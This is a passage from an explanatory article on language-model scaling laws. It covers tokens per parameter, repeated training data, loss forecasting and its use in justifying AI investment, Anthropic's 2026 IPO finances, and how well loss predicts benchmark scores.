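| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2,800 | 82 |
| AliceAI 80B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 5,800 | 220 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 376 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 |
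| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 22 trillion | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Chinchilla used all its parameters for every token, so neither column is strictly comparable with its ratio when the model is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost exactly twenty tokens per parameter if all its parameters are counted, and 670 if only those used for each token are counted. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model allows the closest comparison because it also uses all its parameters for every token. It was trained on 34 times the recommended amount of text. By the refitted formula, a model of about 114 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a third of the training compute, but it would take three and a half times as much compute to run. After about 17 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would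 have used less compute in total, including training. Limited memory is another reason to train a smaller model. The K2-Horizon family includes models meant for phones and home computers, which could not hold the compute-optimal alternative.

Running costs may not fully explain the departure from twenty, because the best ratio for training alone is uncertain at large scales. Videau and colleagues extrapolated several scaling laws to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the compute of the runs used to fit them. The Chinchilla formula gave an optimal ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while their own formula gave 20 to 40.

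Token counts are also an imprecise measure of training data because they depend on the tokenizer. Motif 3, a model intended to be strong in Korean, maths and code, has a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. Its training data came to 12.5 trillion tokens, but would have come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared in *Motif 3* (2026).

### When text runs out

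Training small models for longer requires a lot of text, and people write new text much more slowly than companies add computing power. For languages such as Basque and Punjabi, a cleaned collection of web text may contain only about 100 million tokens. Developers can make up for the shortage by training on the same text for several epochs, or complete passes.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what these repeats are worth. They kept the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number, D′:

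D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose value, and the group's fitted value was about 15. The formula gives these values for 100 billion unique tokens.

| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
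| 4 | 400 billion | 370 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. In a direct test, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

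The formula becomes inaccurate after many passes because it assumes that repetition never does harm. A model trained on the same text too many times begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose for the rest of the 100-pass run. The minimum fell to 3.805 when they replaced some input tokens at random, reversed some passages and sometimes trained the model to predict a few tokens ahead.

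How many passes a developer can afford depends on the size of the model as well. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on an equal amount of fresh text. The increase in loss, in bits per byte, was close to

0.02 × (R × N/U)^1.07.

The damage from repeating text grows with the number of repeats and shrinks as the amount of unique text per parameter grows. For a model of 300 million parameters, training on 6 billion tokens four times adds about 0.003 bits per byte to the loss, while training on 600 million tokens four times adds about 0.03. This helps reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about whether repetition hurts large models more. It does when the collection of text is fixed, where the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2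 billion. If the text grows in step with the model, the best number hardly changes.

Chai and Xiong also calculated the best split for a fixed stock of text. It stayed at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, slightly below the 25 they found for fresh text. Scarcity therefore pushes developers towards somewhat larger models, even though these cost more to run. Past a certain point, more compute raised the loss however they divided it between model size and passes over the text. The fit used models with at most 361 million parameters, so the exact limits may differ for commercial models. Showing the model one portion of the text many times before moving to the next also raised the loss, by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

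Developers can also change the kind of model or generate more training text. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage, need two to five times as much data as ordinary models at the same compute. But Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that these models tolerate far more repetition of their training data. The K2-Horizon team used language models to generate about 10 trillion tokens of its training data.

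### Better text, and what a loss figure refers to

Two text collections of the same size can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Researchers tried to separate the contribution of better text from that of better model recipes (the network design, optimiser and training settings) in an experiment published in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

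At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12. Switching to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. When both improved together, the measured gain was a factor of 1.57 per year, which compounds to about 15 over the six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

The budget was about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, which probably makes data look more important relative to recipes. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, and many recipe improvements since 2019 were designed to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up in a small experiment. The result is good evidence that selecting text matters a lot for small models, but it doesn't establish that data contributed three times as much as recipes to the progress of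 the largest ones.

The researchers had to judge the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They could not compare losses across training collections because each collection has its own irreducible loss. A model trained on product listings in a fixed format could reach a very low loss on more listings and still have learned much less than a model with a higher loss on novels. Losses within one collection are comparable, and the researchers used them to choose the best model size. But test scores can favor some collections over others. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests covered little of what it contains.

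A loss figure is therefore meaningful only if the test text is named. OpenAI's loss of 0.76 on its own code cannot be compared with the 1.94 that DeepMind's formula gives for Chinchilla. Scoring every model on the same text, in bits per byte, removes much of this problem, but the choice of text can still determine which model looks best. The AI company Magic scored several base models on documents it had kept out of its own training data and published the results in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

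| Test text (bits per byte) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.203 |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.619 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have almost the same loss on code and papers, but Nemotron's loss on the maths solutions is 9% lower. Estimates of training efficiency vary even more between types of text. Magic calculated from its own scaling curves that its recipe needs 47 times less compute than Nemotron's to reach the same loss on code, but only 15 times less on maths. Magic had used another language model, Kimi K3, to write the maths solutions, so a low loss on them partly reflects how well a model predicts Kimi K3's writing.

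## How scaling laws made compute spending predictable to investors

The largest training runs are too expensive for a developer to try several versions and keep the best. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave this as its main reason for learning to forecast the results of large runs. A developer that can forecast the loss before paying for the run can also give investors some idea of what their money will buy.

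### Forecasting a large run from small ones

The developer first chooses a training recipe and a mix of text, then uses them to train a series of small models, each with more compute than the last. It fits a curve to their final losses and extends the curve to the compute planned for the large run to predict that run's loss. Doing this for two recipes shows which is likely to reach a lower loss at full size, even if it does worse at small scale. After the run, the developer can also use the forecast as a check, because a loss well above the curve suggests that something went wrong in training.

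Anthropic's Science of Scaling team does this work. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, said in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the team gives the results of useful experiments to the people who decide on big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. He also warned that controlled experiments are hard to run because so many things change at once.

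For GPT-4, OpenAI used a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute leaves the same fraction of the reducible loss. Suppose three trial runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, end at losses of 3.00, 2.40 and 2.00. The loss fell by 0.60 and then by 0.40, so each tenfold increase leaves two thirds of the reducible loss. If the pattern continues, the floor is 1.20, and a run with 10,000 times the compute of the third will reach 1.36.

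Small errors grow when a developer extrapolates this far. If a slightly wrong setting had raised the third run's loss to 2.02, the same calculation would give 1.47 for the large run. A 1% error in one small run moves the forecast by 8%, so developers fit the curve to many runs and try hard to keep the recipe constant.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

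OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill, the pass rate on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, fell roughly as a power law in compute. The small models used for this forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

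Because the measure is logarithmic, it shows improvement even when successes are rare. A model that improves from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred still fails almost every time, but the measure falls from 6.9 to 4.6. Those rare successes have to be observed, however, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them. It registered its forecasts for GPT-4 before training ended. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

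This was a demanding test of the loss forecast, since the wrong formula would probably have missed after a ten-thousandfold extrapolation. But it was a single training run at one company, which published the forecast after it knew the result and withheld the model's size, compute and training data. Outsiders cannot repeat the fit or find out whether other forecasts failed. The HumanEval result is even narrower, because it covers only problems that small models could already sometimes solve. OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict, and forecasts of other benchmark scores have often failed.

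### From predictable loss to predictable returns

A year before GPT-4's release, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. Most speculative research requires an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain result. With a scaling law, a company can calculate the resources needed to reach a given loss and compare their cost with the value of the result. This makes the spending easier to defend inside a large institution.

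Ganguli and colleagues stated that the argument depends on something of economic value improving smoothly as the loss falls, since otherwise a company can't calculate its return. In support, they offered one small experiment in which language models got better at recommending products as they grew, with hardly any training data for that task. They also thought that averaging would help, because a search company earns money from all its queries together, even if nobody can tell in advance which ones a better model will improve.

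The same paper mainly warns that particular abilities, including harmful ones, can appear without notice even though total loss is predictable. The researchers expected companies to build and release large models anyway, for profit, scientific interest and prestige. All seven of Anthropic's founders were among the authors, so they were describing their own company as well as the rest of the industry. At the time, estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at several million dollars.

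By August 2024, OpenAI was presenting the argument to chip designers. In *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Cai (2024) set out a "bull case" for AI compute, arguing that returns to scale had been predictable and looked likely to continue, and that more intelligent models would attract more use. Cai compared the trend with the growth of solar power and with Moore's law, both of which continued for decades. The comparison gives some general support for expecting steady trends to continue, but the claim that more intelligent models will attract more use needs evidence from customers.

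Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations*, a blog post of 9 February 2025, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it (the passage is reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering). He added that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

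The logarithmic relationship alone gives investors little reason to spend more. If one more unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources, the unit after that takes a hundred times, and investors will do worse with each step unless its value also rises at least tenfold. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on the claim about value. Scaling laws provide no evidence for that claim, because they were fitted to losses and don't measure what people will pay. "Intelligence" in this sense also has no agreed unit, so nobody can check the logarithmic relationship the way OpenAI checked its loss forecast.

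### The price of halving the reducible loss

The Chinchilla formula makes the diminishing returns explicit. Halving the loss from limited size takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the loss from limited data takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. Doing both halves the whole reducible loss and keeps the split between size and data optimal. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, it has to grow by a factor of

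2^(1/α) × 2^(1/β) = 2^(1/α + 1/β).

Under the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, or about 90 times the compute. Under the refitted exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.35 and 0.37, it takes about 47 times the compute. The last column of the table shows what this would cost a company whose previous run cost $100 million, if prices and training methods stayed the same.

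| Reducible loss remaining | Compute needed, published exponents | Compute needed, refitted exponents | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 1 | $100 million |
| One half | 91 times | 47 times | $5 billion to $9 billion |
| One quarter | 8,300 times | 2,200 times | $220 billion to $830 billion |
| One eighth | 760,000 times | 105,000 times | $10 trillion to $76 trillion |

For a model like Chinchilla, the first halving of the reducible loss would lower the total loss only from 1.94 to about 1.81, according to the published constants. Cai's talk cited an estimate that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, one halving takes between 2.4 and 3.3 years.

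Actual costs grow more slowly than the table suggests, because chips get cheaper and because better text and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. The high price may also be worth paying, since a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, as it did with Chinchilla, and that gain may be worth far more than the last one. The table shows only that steady progress in loss requires spending to multiply rather than stay level.

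America's biggest technology companies spent $450 billion on infrastructure in 2025. In July 2026, Mint expected them to spend $900 billion that year and $1.4 trillion in 2027, much of it on AI. By then, they had borrowed more than $400 billion in 2026.

### Revenue, timing and competitors

A loss forecast does not cover revenue, delivery dates or rival companies. The most detailed public evidence on these comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's compute spending as follows, where the last row is an estimated minimum.

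| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute for serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company linked the rise to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in that second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

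These figures are good evidence that Anthropic can sell its models' output for much more than it costs to produce, since serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. The figures are weaker evidence about the return on training, because most of the compute bill in any quarter pays for research and for models not yet on sale, while the revenue comes from models trained earlier. The ratio of revenue to compute spending also rises when demand grows faster than new chips arrive, and Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had.

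Anthropic has to order computing capacity long before it knows what customers will want, and it warned that its margins could shrink if new hardware arrived before the revenue to pay for it. Press totals for its commitments differ according to what they include. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* pointed out that the October filing left the overall sum blank. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* counted more than $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. Including chip leases, the total exceeded $750 billion.

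A later version of the prospectus listed $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half is due by the end of 2030, which is over $100 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. Two more quarters of growth at the same rate would bring that to about $140 billion a year, but if growth stopped, the yearly payments would exceed the company's revenue.

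Scaling laws cannot predict Anthropic's revenue growth, because pretraining loss does not reflect competition or customers' spending decisions. Third-quarter revenue was up 45% on the quarter before, a third of the growth rate in the second quarter. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* attributes part of the slowdown to OpenAI's programming tool gaining users quickly, large customers such as Meta and Microsoft steering their staff towards in-house tools, and companies of all kinds beginning to limit what their engineers spent on AI.

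Competition also shortens the time a developer has to earn back the cost of a model. Altman wrote in the same post, quoted by Willison (2025), that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This benefits users, but a company that stops improving its models must soon sell them at a fraction of the old price. Azhar (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Training is therefore more like a running cost than a one-off investment with a known payoff.

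thezvi, in a close reading of the prospectus, takes the core of the business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI models to build better ones. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If it does, the compute needed for a given loss could fall faster than any curve fitted to past runs would suggest, which would help the company but make the old curve a worse guide.

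Lenders have had to price these uncertainties. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing facilities for Anthropic, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. The largest part, $34.5 billion, was for buying Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt.

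Most lenders wanted more security than Anthropic's promise to pay. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%. Its lenders are also last in line for repayment, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise. Even so, investors supplied most of the money by relying on a contract, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's credit. They did not have to rely on scaling laws, though these may have persuaded Anthropic to order the chips.

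### The reported plateau and the share falls of 2026

Doubts about the technical side of the argument became public in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that there was no wall.

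These accounts described the quality of models and included no loss curves, so they could not show that a scaling law had failed. A new model can disappoint even when the law holds exactly. By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained with ten times the compute still has about two thirds of the reducible loss, and customers may not notice the difference. Loss continued to fall after GPT-4, from about 0.91 to about 0.76 for a later model on OpenAI's own code, according to figures Pachocki gave in November 2026. Meanwhile, developers had moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering, and pretraining loss does not measure those gains.

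By 2026 investors worried more about who would profit than about whether models would improve. Shares in the biggest AI companies fell 15% from a peak in June to late July. On 28 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its revenue had grown 25% but that it had spent $51.4 billion in one quarter on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. After that spending, its cash flow was negative $9 billion. Its shares fell by as much as 13%, cutting its market value by $500 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*.

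The newspaper said the companies kept spending because of scaling laws, which it described as showing that a model "gets smarter and makes fewer mistakes" as its resources grow. Investors usually hear the idea in this form, but Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas predict only the loss.

The companies told shareholders that they must keep buying compute to remain competitive. Changwon Chung, an analyst at the Japanese bank Nomura, called the race "a game of chicken which nobody can quit", because a company that falls behind could lose even its core business. Nomura estimated a 75% chance that the spending race would continue. Economists at Morgan Stanley also expected American spending on AI infrastructure to be higher in 2027 than in 2026, because demand for computing still exceeded supply.

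In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described an investment with a fairly predictable return. Fear of being left behind is a different reason to spend. A company that spends for this reason may be acting sensibly even if it expects a poor return, provided that the alternative is worse. Its shareholders can accept that reasoning and still decide that the shares are worth less. If every large company reasons this way, outsiders can infer little from the total spending about how profitable any of them expects it to be.

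Anthropic's share sale went ahead during these falls. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost 4.4% in the week before the company set its price, yet investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, suggested that the market was moving past "investment in compute at any cost" and that investors would now judge companies by what their compute produced.

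## How far loss predicts scores on specific tasks

Customers judge a model by how well it answers questions or writes code, and developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A loss forecast is useful to them only if models with lower loss also do better on these tasks. Among models that share a training recipe, benchmark scores mostly improve as loss falls, at least when averaged over many tasks. Scores on single tasks are much harder to forecast, and some recipe changes raise a model's loss but improve its later scores.

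### From loss to average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. They plotted each model's average error rate on 17 tasks against its loss on web pages kept out of training. The points followed the curve

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL).

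L is the loss, and ε is the error rate that a very bad model approaches. The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to the measurements. Since e^L is the perplexity, the formula is a power law in perplexity with a ceiling at ε.

Under this formula, each further drop in loss of the same size improves the score by more than the one before. Suppose ε is 85%, γ is 1, and a model with a loss of 3.0 gets 65% of the questions wrong. At a loss of 2.5, the error rate is 52%, a drop of 13 percentage points. At 2.0, it is 31%, a further drop of 21 points.

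To forecast a large model's score, Gadre and colleagues predicted its loss from its size and training data, then converted that loss into an error rate. They fitted the first step to five small models and the second to the same five plus one with 1.4 billion parameters. They forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. Training it took 20 times as much compute as training the other six combined. The table gives the difference between the forecast and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

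| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecast for the average score across tasks was excellent, but forecasts for single tasks were often useless. The average is easier to predict because scores above their forecasts offset scores below them.

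The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 percentage points, which removed tasks that small models could not do at all. The near-perfect figure for RedPajama is probably partly luck too, because the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6% when the group left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step. Forecasting the loss alone was just as reliable with about a tenth of the compute.

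A large model trained on little text can have the same loss as a small model trained on a lot. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether two such models also get the same scores. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 tasks. When they plotted score against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, copies with lower loss almost always scored higher (rank correlation −0.996). Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, showed the same pattern.

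This result supports training small models for longer, since a model's scores seem to depend on its loss and hardly at all on its size. But Du and colleagues used the same text mix, tokenizer and network design throughout, and the relationship between loss and scores is much less reliable when those change.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

On four of the 12 tasks, scores did not improve at all at first. These were MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Every model performed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. A developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen a flat line with no sign of the coming rise. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text mix and tokenizer.)

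Researchers call abilities that are absent in weaker models and present in stronger ones emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the test. If an answer is ℓ tokens long and counts only when every token is right, the error rate is roughly

Err ≈ 1 − PP^(−ℓ),

where PP is the model's perplexity. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their own formula, with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer. The table applies it to an answer of ten tokens.

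| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting each token, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

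This explanation works well for long answers but less well for MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters. Accuracy on such a question is still all-or-nothing, so Du and colleagues replaced it with two measures that can show partial progress. The first was the probability the model gave the correct option, which stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). It improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving every option a probability of 0.25. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

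All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but it does not explain every jump. Du and colleagues suspect that question difficulty matters. The reading test RACE has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU but supplies the passage that contains the answer. Scores on RACE rose from the start, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to have held the models back on MMLU.

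Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on whether the correct option gets more probability than each wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%. A medium model gives them 4% and 5%, and a large model 12% and 6%. The probability of the correct answer rises with each model, but only the medium model gets the question wrong. Pretraining loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, not on how the model divides the rest among the alternatives, so a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option separately.

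### How often forecasts for single tasks work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks in the results published by Gadre's group. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the rest, as the loss fell, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

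The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else might classify a few of the tasks differently. The largest of these models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the irregular tasks would probably look smoother if the plots included much better models. That would be of little use for forecasting, which has to rely on small models.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training collection looks better, even when the models and their task scores stay the same. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an event, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the C4 models appeared to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure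 loss reversed which collection looked better.

Details of the test matter too. On CommonsenseQA, scores for Gadre's models changed direction as the loss fell, while scores for another group's models followed a clean trend. The two groups used different network designs and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues left another task, SIQA, out of this comparison because the testing software had a faulty answer key for it.

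A partial remedy for tasks that small models fail completely is to make the tasks easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. They then fitted a single formula to the results at every level of help:

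Accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(aC + bH + c)).

C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, A and B are the top and bottom of the fitted curve, and F is a floor for models that almost always fail. Because C and H are added inside σ, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

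The team tried this on Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved only 0.5% to 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the largest, trained with 10²³ operations, solved 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations gave a forecast 13 percentage points too low. The formula with hints, using the stronger model, came within 3 points. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

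The small Delphi models therefore differed in ability, but the original test was too hard to show it. When shown half the words of the solution, all but the very smallest scored above 7%, and their scores rose smoothly with compute. The method needs a worked solution for every problem, and the Delphi forecast also relied on several training runs at most compute levels. With only one run at each level, the forecast's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

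### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. Two models can produce the same probabilities through different internal calculations, and one model's calculations may be more useful for a new task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this with artificial text. They generated the text from rules they wrote or with an existing language model, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained networks of 2 million to 730 million parameters to fill in hidden words, until many of the networks had almost reached that loss.

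The group often tested the finished networks with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while reading. Larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0% to 6.9% depending on the text. With further training, accuracy on later tasks also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, by 1.6% for one kind of artificial text and 4.0% for another.

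The group also made a network of 235 million parameters worse at later tasks, without changing its loss, by adding a training objective designed to do so. For comparison, they tested a probe on a table of the exact probabilities, which by definition has the lowest possible loss. Both tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in the artificial sentences.

| What the probe used | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
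|---|---|---|---|
| Network with normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Perfect prediction gave the worst result. The normal network had evidently computed something about the grammar that was not easy to recover from its final probabilities.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how flat the loss is around the network's parameters. In a flat region, small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the random noise in ordinary training pushes a network towards flatter regions even after its loss has stopped falling. On a third task, the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the spoiled network's parameters as around the normal network's.

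These effects were strongest close to the lowest possible loss, and the group lacked the resources to get that close with real text. Du and colleagues argue that large language models are still far from that point. The experiments show that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, but they are therefore weak evidence about how much commercial models with equal loss differ. Liu and colleagues also cite some evidence from more ordinary training, in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on downstream tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same loss. Kaplan's group had found that a model's shape hardly mattered, but they measured only loss.

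### When further pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

How well a base model learns during post-training matters as much as what it can already do. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares copies of the same models saved at different points in pretraining. When researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, those pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens did worse than earlier ones at following instructions and on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. The same happened when researchers fine-tuned the model to work with images.

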